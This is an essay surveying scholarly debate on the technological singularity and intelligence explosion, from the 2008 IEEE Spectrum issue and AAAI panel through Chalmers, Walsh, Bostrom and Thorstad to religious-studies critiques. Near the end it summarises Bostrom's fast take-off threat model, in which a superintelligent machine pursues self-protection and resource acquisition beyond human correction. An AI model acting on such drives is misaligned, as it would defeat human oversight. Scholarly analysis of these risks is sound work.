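*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the world's largest society of electrical engineers, gave most of its June 2008 issue to the singularity. The editors were hostile to the popular version of the idea. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette wrote that Kurzweil's belief in indefinite life was wrong "because we all know it's wrong", which is not an argument. His point about timing was better. Forecasters put the singularity about 25 years away, soon enough to save themselves from death. That is a reason to suspect wishful thinking, though the forecast could still be correct.

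Zorpette said that, with a few exceptions, he had chosen contributors who had not publicly embraced or rejected the idea. They disagreed widely. The subtitle of the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) called the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones said that swarms of tiny medical robots were as far from current work as interplanetary travel is from a horse and buggy. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, expected machine intelligence to change the economy more dramatically than farming or industry had.

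Brooks took a position in between. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) accepted that people are machines, and that engineers should in principle be able to build others with human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. But he expected the singularity to be a period rather than a sudden "big bang", with machines improving generation by generation and people adding devices to their own bodies. He did not fear a takeover because he thought people would always stay a step ahead by putting the new technology into their own heads. His argument assumes that engineers can upgrade brains as fast as computers, but so far brain implants have developed far more slowly than AI.

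Brooks also named four abilities that any AGI would need (reproduced in Ross's abridged text of the issue): the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old's language, while robots still struggle with manual dexterity. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing whether a machine was conscious by asking it to describe the gist of a picture, including what was where and why. They wrote that no program came close to passing. Many models can now do this, but few people take it as proof that they are conscious, so the test was probably a poor one.

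In the issue's final piece, Vinge repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He conceded to Nordmann that trends are a risky basis for forecasts. In a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003. But Slammer only copied itself, so its speed doesn't show how fast software can get smarter.

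The magazine also asked ten well-known technologists and scientists for their opinions. According to *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008), a blog post about the issue, only three expected a singularity within 70 years. Gordon Moore, the source of Moore's law, called himself a sceptic but said he did not know why. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought engineers would build machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but he too made the argument from S-curves, that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and must therefore end.

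The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a similar view the same year in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this was less likely than enthusiasts believed and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

### The AAAI panel

The profession's first official response came from the AAAI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The terms of reference, which the AAAI still publishes, cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the "inevitable march" towards a singularity. They include a request that the panel respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

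The 25 members, including the two chairs, were nearly all established AI researchers, among them Thrun, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. They split into three groups: one on the pace of AI and concerns about control, one on nearer-term disruption, and one on ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, nineteen of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced a public session at the main international AI conference in July, where the panel presented its work.

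Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and equal scepticism about a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's first group suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

Horvitz and Selman did not set out those reasons in their interim report, and AAAI's page on the panel has no final report. They came closest when they contrasted AI with genetic engineering in 1975. Biologists had then faced a sudden breakthrough and a moratorium, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its researchers found a little disappointing. The contrast was accurate in 2009, but like Hanson's historical cases, it concerned research done by people.

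The panel's members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take, so that technical work could show how likely and how dangerous each was. If researchers had not yet defined the event well enough to study it, the planned publicity campaign had little basis for assuring the public that it was improbable.

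The panel was more specific about nearer-term problems, and in hindsight it chose them well. It recommended work on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, on smooth handovers of control between people and machines, and on defences against malicious software that learns. The ethics group asked who would be liable for a machine's unforeseen decisions, and how dealing with machines that seem to care about them would affect people. Horvitz later traced Stanford's long-running review of the field, the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, to this panel.

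### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, later supplied the reasons that the panel had not given. His paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gave six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence, and the AAAI's magazine published a version in 2017. Walsh defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and its intelligence then grows exponentially until it far exceeds ours. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so a superhuman machine would not refute him unless its intelligence had grown in this way.

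Walsh first adapted Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster. He argued that the dog still would not play chess, so faster chips alone will not bring intelligence. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark in *IEEE Spectrum* that processing power "is not a pixie dust".

The reply to Walsh's example of a sped-up dog is that the proposals start with human-level AI. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers imagines that his laboratory builds such an AI on a Friday at noon and leaves the computers running over the weekend. He estimates that electronics are a million to a hundred million times as fast as neurons. Even at the lower figure, the machine would have had about 8,200 years to think by Monday noon, though it could not have run many experiments in that time. Recent evidence also somewhat weakens Walsh's claim that intelligence is much more than thinking "faster or longer".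 Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and the same model usually does better on hard problems when it has more time. In 2025 such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But developers had to train them to use the time well, so Walsh's narrower point, that speed is not enough, still holds.

Walsh also objected that many accounts treat human intelligence as a tipping point. He argued that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us that we are not special, and that it is unclear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest one. He considered it circular to reply that humans are special because they can design intelligence, since this assumes that we are clever enough to start the runaway improvement.

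However, the threshold that matters is the ability to do AI research, which is narrower than human intelligence. People are the benchmark because their research has demonstrably improved AI systems for decades, so the comparison is not circular. Whether AI that reaches this threshold would improve at a runaway pace depends on the returns to further research. Walsh's doubt about a single tipping point has held up well so far. Models have overtaken people at different tasks in different years, and their role in research has grown gradually, much as Brooks expected.

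Walsh considered his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. It holds that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. Chalmers had written that once machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh questioned this because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made machines much better at recognising speech and images without making deep learning itself any better. Researchers had improved deep learning by hand. He added that people also learn particular skills far more easily than they learn how to learn.

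That was a good description of speech recognition systems, but it applies less well to systems that program, because improving a learning algorithm is itself a programming task. The comparison with people is weak too, since nobody can rewrite their own neurons or test a thousand altered copies of themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write programs and keeps the ones that score best. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. By late 2026, models wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research. These developments challenge this argument more than the other five. Walsh had concluded that people might have to program superhuman machines "painfully ourselves", but they already have a great deal of help from AI. Still, a 1% saving is far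 from runaway improvement, and people still set most of the goals and check the results.

The argument from diminishing returns is harder to judge. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, a machine can improve for ever and still level off. Walsh thought most AI systems had behaved like this, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later. He also cited the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

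Allen applied his "complexity brake" mainly to research on the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways he thought the software for human-level AI could be achieved, including gaining a detailed scientific understanding of the brain and building something equivalent from scratch. Developers have since made great progress building AI from scratch without a theory of the brain, so the brake has mattered less than he expected. His general point that progress gets harder as understanding advances still holds. Hanson had addressed this problem in *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), arguing that a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, even as the easy ones run out. Charles Jones's equation includes much the same two opposing forces.

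The progress of 2025 and 2026 does not show which force is stronger. Capabilities rose fast, but so did spending on chips and data centres, and that growth in spending could have produced rapid progress even if returns were falling. A better test would be whether progress continued at the same pace after spending levelled off.

Walsh's fifth argument is that intelligence may have limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, like Dunbar's number, which relates the size of a primate's brain to the size of its social group and suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. This example partly weakens his argument, because the limit rises with brain size, and engineers can enlarge a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. Walsh also saw no reason to think that people are close to the limit, so runaway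 growth in machine intelligence may be possible before reaching it. The performance of AI systems so far doesn't show where the limit is.

The last argument comes from the theory of computation. The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that even exponential improvements in hardware barely help. For example, if a computer can just manage to try every possible order of 20 items, one a million times as powerful could manage only 24. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. These are theorems, so no achievement of 2025 or 2026 could overturn them. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, but this does not contradict the theorems, because a program can prove one difficult result without having a method that decides every mathematical statement.

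But people are subject to the same theorems and have built better AI systems anyway. As Walsh acknowledged, the theory is largely about the worst case, and much of AI consists of shortcuts that usually work. The theorems would stop an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI were a problem with no good shortcut, and Walsh gave no reason to think it is.

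## What did philosophers make of the argument?

Philosophers first had to find out what supporters of the singularity were claiming. By 2009, Amnon Eden and his colleagues were stuck in their study of the debate because they could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking. Accounts of the singularity differed on whether it would involve superintelligent machines or enhanced people, whether it was an event or a period, and whether anything like it had happened before.

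In July 2009 Eden ran a track called "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) in Barcelona. ECAP's *Call for Papers* took accelerating progress as its starting point. For a second track, in Munich in October 2010, Eden (2010) asked more basic questions about what the hypothesis claims and whether any evidence could refute it. Speakers tried out methods for estimating the risks and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. According to Eden, the main conclusion was that the issues needed clarifying and that nobody had yet properly debated the hypothesis on its merits.

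Eden also reports that no participant thought people should ignore the risks of AI. This is weak evidence of what philosophers in general believed, because the participants were already interested. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute who had spoken in Barcelona, encouraged others to submit papers for Munich. He wrote that good work could "help to legitimate and cultivate the field", and that the institute might pay some speakers' travel costs.

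### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, supplied a much clearer statement of the argument in 2010. He had thought about an intelligence explosion since his time as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory, and an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit led him to write about it. In his article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers distinguished three levels:

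- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
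4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Each line of the argument holds only in the absence of "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He chose long periods to make the premises easier to accept. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

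Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses them too. John Searle held that even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

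The evolutionary argument was weaker. Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in a reply that intelligent beings always find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it fails to do so almost everywhere else. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how hard it is to produce intelligence. They found some better evidence in animals such as octopuses, which evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation.

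Developers have since made great progress with machine learning, another route that Chalmers listed, so the first premise now looks like the safest of the three.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce cleverer children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program or learning algorithm. Chalmers expected that if people emulated a brain first, experiments on the emulation would help them find an extendible method.

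Given this definition, AI+ follows almost automatically once an extendible method has produced AI. A critic can still object that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that our ability to build minds stops at our own level, but Chalmers found neither very plausible. A better objection is that the definition doesn't specify how far the method can be extended. Chalmers set AI at the level of an average person and AI+ beyond the most intelligent person who has ever lived, so a method that people can improve only a little might produce AI but never AI+.

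### Where the third premise could fail

The intelligence explosion is in the third premise. Chalmers calls the first machine that is more intelligent than its makers AI₁. It builds AI₂, which builds AI₃, and so on, and each machine exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount, such as 10%. If this is always possible, the machines will eventually reach any given level of intelligence.

Chalmers named the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example of how it might fail, he described a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares the two cases, starting from a human level of 1.

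| Generation | Every step adds 10% | Each step adds half the previous percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Chalmers suggested a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for AI++. In the sequence with steady 10% steps, the machines pass that threshold in the 49th generation. In the sequence with shrinking steps, every machine is still better than its maker, but none is more than 22% better than people. Both sequences begin with the same machine, so people could not tell from building AI+ alone which one had started.

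Chalmers supported the thesis by pointing out that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet he could help to design a computer and most people could not. This example shows that returns can be large at one point on the scale, but not that they stay large for 49 generations. Turing also built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers.

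Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, replacing intelligence with any capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability. In this version, the explosion matters to us only if other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, grow along with that capacity. He said that whether they do is a substantive open question. Programming was a good example, since AI companies now use their models' programming skills to help build the next models.

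A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley showed how much depends on the thesis by proposing a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers later printed. A superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and because human brains limit what pupils can learn. Defenders of Good's argument can answer that engineers can enlarge a computer but not a pupil's brain. But this is a claim about engineering that Good's reasoning alone does not establish.

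Chalmers thought that defeaters were a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might prevent it, or the machines might not want to create successors. He considered the motivational ones the most likely. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the United States would stop such research, they generally thought it would not, because a foreign power might succeed first.

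The exception for defeaters makes the conclusion weaker than it looks. Suppose each new machine needs ten times as many chips as the last, and the money runs out after three generations. This could refute the proportionality thesis, or the shortage of money could count as a defeater and leave the thesis intact. Chalmers admitted that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the means to use it is blurry. If all shortages count as defeaters, the argument could be sound even if no explosion happens.

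### The symposium of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to Chalmers's article in 2012. The guest editor and Chalmers agreed on the plan at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson, as Awret recalls in *Introduction* (2012). Chalmers counted about four of the 26 contributions as firmly supporting the likelihood of a singularity, eleven or so as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as rejecting it. Only three of those seven discussed his premises in detail.

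One of them was Drew McDermott, who had criticised Kurzweil's book six years earlier. He objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series, because they require each machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This makes the argument valid, but McDermott could still deny that machines will always improve by that amount. McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed extendible methods only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that he expected more intelligent machines to find new methods after that.

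Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, tried to prove that the argument must fail. In the theory of computation, an ordinary computer cannot turn itself into a machine of a more powerful class, one that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord concluded that ordinary AI could never create AI++. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a machine of a higher class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, which may also include machines far more intelligent than Einstein. This reply is convincing because Bringsjord had redefined intelligence as membership of a class, which is not what people normally mean by the word.

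Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade, and cultures accumulate knowledge, so he thought people would reach AI++ eventually even without an explosion. Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the difference between a human and a mouse.

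Jesse Prinz accepted more of the argument and drew a gloomier conclusion. He used Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which we are probably in a simulation if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. He thought they would probably destroy us before we created a superintelligence that could threaten them. He added that if we are not simulated, disease, weapons or environmental damage may destroy us before a singularity occurs.

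Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards, as scientists do now when they leave a program running overnight. A simulation that nobody watches has little chance of influencing its makers, so they would have no reason to stop it. Both men were guessing how unknown beings would behave. In any case, Prinz had described a defeater without attacking any of the three premises, and Chalmers was content to conclude that there will be a singularity unless a defeater prevents it.

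### Would anyone notice?

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but thought it left out what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing power rises without limit, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more intelligent than people. He argued that the first can happen without the second.

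Hutter imagined a society of simulated minds in a virtual world. If faster computers sped up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. If the first simulated year took one real year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the inhabitants would live through infinitely many years in two real years, without becoming any more intelligent.

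People outside would not see an intelligence explosion either. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Hutter expected the simulated society to compress its information as tightly as possible, and perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise. An observer might therefore be unable to tell a superintelligent civilisation from a hot lump of matter. If the society kept turning more of the planet into computers, people would notice the loss of resources, but still not the intelligence.

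If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions. But they also receive less new information for each hour of thought, so Hutter suspected that the benefit has a limit. This is a more precise version of the doubt about Vinge's fast thinkers, who would still have to wait for experiments.

Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it does, because nobody can play better than a perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer can calculate it. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed a general measure of intelligence, which scores an agent between 0 and 1 by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. The scale has a maximum by design, so a score on it cannot grow without limit.

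This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the result depends on the scale. Hutter showed that if a program's score, *I*, rises steadily towards 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) rises to infinity. A score of 0.9 becomes 10, and a score of 0.999 becomes 1,000. Chalmers had made the converse point, that any argument for an explosion fails on some rescaled measure. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so we have to ask what a machine with a given score can do. Hutter doubted that people are near the maximum, but could not rule it out.

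In his reply, Chalmers said that both groups would probably notice something. The inhabitants of the virtual world could compare themselves with processes that probably would not speed up, and better algorithms would change how they think. He agreed that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and gave the example of a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. This being might not be AI++ by his definition, because speed alone does not count as intelligence, but a government that faced it would hardly care about the difference. A speed explosion among minds as good as ours would be enough to transform the world, even if Hutter is right that it would not be an intelligence explosion.

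Daniel Dennett spent most of *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) reading Chalmers's article as a cunningly plotted mystery story, which he thought was really about Chalmers's theory of consciousness. His one direct objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be distorted by our view of ourselves. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something we care about.

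Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

### A book with rebuttals

Eden had meanwhile decided to have the two sides answer each other in print. He and three co-editors invited nearly every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject to write an essay, then asked known critics of each view for a short reply. The essays and replies were published as the 441-page *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013). The editors gave the essayists fifteen questions, developed from the list for Munich, and asked them to turn the singularity into a coherent claim that evidence could refute.

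The replies are often more useful than the essays. In his reply to Theodore Modis, for example, Kurzweil described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is evidence against Vinge's half-joking rule that software improves much more slowly than hardware, though one problem proves little about software in general.

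Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, argued in "The Slowdown Hypothesis" that research on AI reveals new problems faster than it solves old ones. When researchers study an ability such as vision, they find that it consists of several abilities, each of which needs its own research. In a simple version of their model, researchers close a fifth of the remaining gap between people and machines in every known ability every five years, but the number of known abilities also grows by a fifth. The total gap is then 1.4 times its original size after 25 years and about 19 times after a century. They also tried a milder version, in which later discoveries matter less, and the gap stayed roughly constant for a hundred years.

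The model makes AI look worse partly because the gap it measures grows whenever researchers discover an ability that machines lack, even though the machines are no worse than before. Plebe and Perconti acknowledged this, but replied that nobody can list all the abilities in advance.

Their historical evidence was accurate at the time but is now out of date. They wrote that no language model in twenty years had matched a small neural network from 1990, and that no artificial system could design new algorithms. Larger neural networks have since mastered language, and AI systems now design algorithms. Training one large network improved many abilities at once, so researchers did not have to work on each newly discovered ability separately.

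In his reply, Yudkowsky complained that the model did not account for the history of intelligence. If returns diminished as the authors supposed, evolution should have taken far longer to get from early hominids to humans than from the first brains to early hominids. In fact it took far less time. Hominid brains grew about fourfold, and the results were much more than four times as impressive. He concluded that returns would have to start diminishing sharply just beyond the human level to prevent an intelligence explosion.

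Yudkowsky was right that Plebe and Perconti had not tested their curve against evolution, but his own evidence is a single case. Much of what people achieved after their brains grew came from language and knowledge accumulated over generations, so the returns to bigger brains alone are hard to estimate. Yudkowsky also claimed that nobody had a realistic model that fitted history without leading to an explosion. Charles Jones's equation is at least a candidate, because it allows for past growth but produces no explosion if new ideas become hard enough to find.

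The physicist Eric Chaisson disputed another part of the idea, that the arrival of superintelligence would be a break with the past. He measures complexity by energy rate density, the amount of energy that flows through a gram of something each second, and argues that it has risen through physical, biological and cultural evolution, from galaxies to living things to aeroplanes. On this scale, the arrival of superintelligence is one more step in a long acceleration. Eden considers this a powerful counterargument, but it does not address how important the step would be. The origin of life was also only one step in cosmic history, and a change of similar size would still be the most important event that people had ever lived through.

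In the book, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello accused believers in the singularity of fideism, which means believing something important on little or no evidence. They argued that a rational person can believe in a weighty, unseen event that is distant in time, such as a Christian miracle, only because of direct observation or a valid argument whose premises are at least probable. They applied this test to the claim that a singularity will happen within a century, and concluded that Good's argument did not pass, even as Chalmers had improved it, though they did not say that the singularity would never happen.

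Their test is poor. It is too lenient in one respect, because an argument can have probable premises and an improbable conclusion. If Chalmers's three premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34%. The test is also too strict, because people reasonably rely on forecasts that nobody has deduced or observed, such as estimates of next year's harvest. It also applies to firm belief, whereas Chalmers gave a probability for human-level AI and defended the rest only in the absence of defeaters. The charge does fit people who announce a date for the singularity without saying how they could be wrong.

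Chalmers thought people had reason to study the singularity even if they didn't believe in it. He wrote that if the chance of one in the next century were only 1%, it would be worth having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

### Bostrom on the speed of take-off

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most influential book on the subject. In it he asked how long it would take to get from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence, a transition he called the take-off. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow take-off was the least likely.

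Bostrom reasoned with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does more of the work of improving itself than people do, it has passed what Bostrom called the crossover point.

Suppose that people contribute 10 units of effort, the system contributes a number of units equal to its level, and recalcitrance stays at 10. At level 1, the system gains 1.1 points a year, nearly all of it through human work. At level 10, the crossover point, it gains 2 points, and at level 100 it gains 11. The yearly gain keeps growing in points, but as a percentage of the system's level it falls towards 10%. So passing the crossover point is not enough for a fast take-off. Recalcitrance also has to be low, or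 to fall as the system improves. If it rose in proportion to the system's level, the yearly gain would shrink from 1.1 points towards 0.1.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers might lack just one crucial insight, and make a huge leap when they found it. By then they might have far more computing power than the new program needed, so they could immediately run it faster or in many copies. A machine that learned to read well could quickly absorb whole libraries. He added that people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a genius, which is small compared with the full range of possible minds, so a machine might cross it very quickly.

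Most of these reasons describe a single jump, because an AI system can gain the knowledge in a library only once and spare computers eventually run out. Developers have already used up some of these reserves. They trained their models on much of the public internet and bought chips as fast as they could, long before the models could do most research on their own. On many tasks, AI systems have taken years to go from weak to expert performance, which is closer to Bostrom's moderate speed than to his fast one. But their progress through the human range does not show how quickly they could move beyond it.

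The speed of the take-off matters to Bostrom because in a fast one, a single project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and its machine's goals would then shape the future. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Building on Omohundro's paper, he also argued that machines with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. Chalmers had called the first claim the Humean view of values, after David Hume, and contrasted it with a Kantian view on which a rational being can revise its values by reasoning. Awret notes that most AI researchers, and Chalmers himself, lean towards the Humean view. If they are right, greater intelligence will not by itself make a machine kind, and a fast take-off would leave people little time to correct a mistake.

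### Thorstad's case against growth

The philosopher David Thorstad finally gave the proportionality thesis the attention that Chalmers had hoped for. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he examined the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth, for five reasons:

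- The claim is extraordinary, so its defenders owe us unusually good evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.
- One part of the process that cannot speed up may hold back all the others.
- Chips and energy are subject to physical limits.
- Large increases in computing power often bring only modest improvements in what a program can do.

Thorstad thought that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had met this burden of proof. He objected that the comparison between Turing and an average person covers only a small part of the scale, and that recalcitrance which is low at the start of a take-off need not stay low. Both criticisms are fair, because Chalmers and Bostrom showed how an explosion could happen but had not measured the returns that would determine whether it does.

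For his second reason, Thorstad relied on research by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and other economists, who found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. This seems to be strong evidence of diminishing returns, but the 18-fold increase was enough to offset them. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, an increase of roughly two million times. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown by a factor closer to two million, which suggests that machine researchers could more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

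This calculation assumes that only research effort limits progress, which is why Thorstad's third reason is stronger than his second. A million programs cannot design a better chip any faster if they all depend on the same factory for test samples. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI systems could keep improving AI software if the supply of chips stayed fixed. They found accelerating progress plausible, judging by how quickly such software had improved in the past, but acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent it.

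## What did sociologists, anthropologists and scholars of religion find?

Most of the sociologists, anthropologists and scholars of religion who wrote about the singularity studied its believers rather than whether it would happen. Andrey Korotayev, who fitted growth curves, was an exception. The others interviewed believers, read their books, spent time in their communities and traced their funding. These methods can explain why an idea attracts money and followers, but they do not measure how fast AI improves.

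### Apocalyptic AI

The best-known of these scholars is Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College in New York. Geraci (2008) argued in his paper *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books about robots and AI merge scientific research with the hopes of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, texts predicting that God will soon replace the present world with a perfect one. His main sources were Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005. He compared them with the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra. For his 2010 book of the same name, he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life.

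Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, divide the shared pattern into four parts:

| Part | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind and machine against body and biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer while evil has power | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with the body |
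| A new world | God will soon establish a perfect kingdom | Evolution will soon produce a world of intelligent machines |
| New bodies | The faithful receive glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines |

Moravec and Kurzweil expected powerful computers to resurrect dead people by simulating them so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals.

The parallel is close, but Geraci defined apocalyptic AI partly by its promise of immortality in machines, so the term naturally fits writers who made that promise and fits other versions of the singularity less well. Good did not mention new bodies or eternal life in his paragraph on the intelligence explosion, and Vinge thought humanity might become extinct. Geraci (2010) acknowledged in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that even one of the popular writers, the engineer Kevin Warwick, expected people to add computers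 to their brains instead of leaving their bodies.

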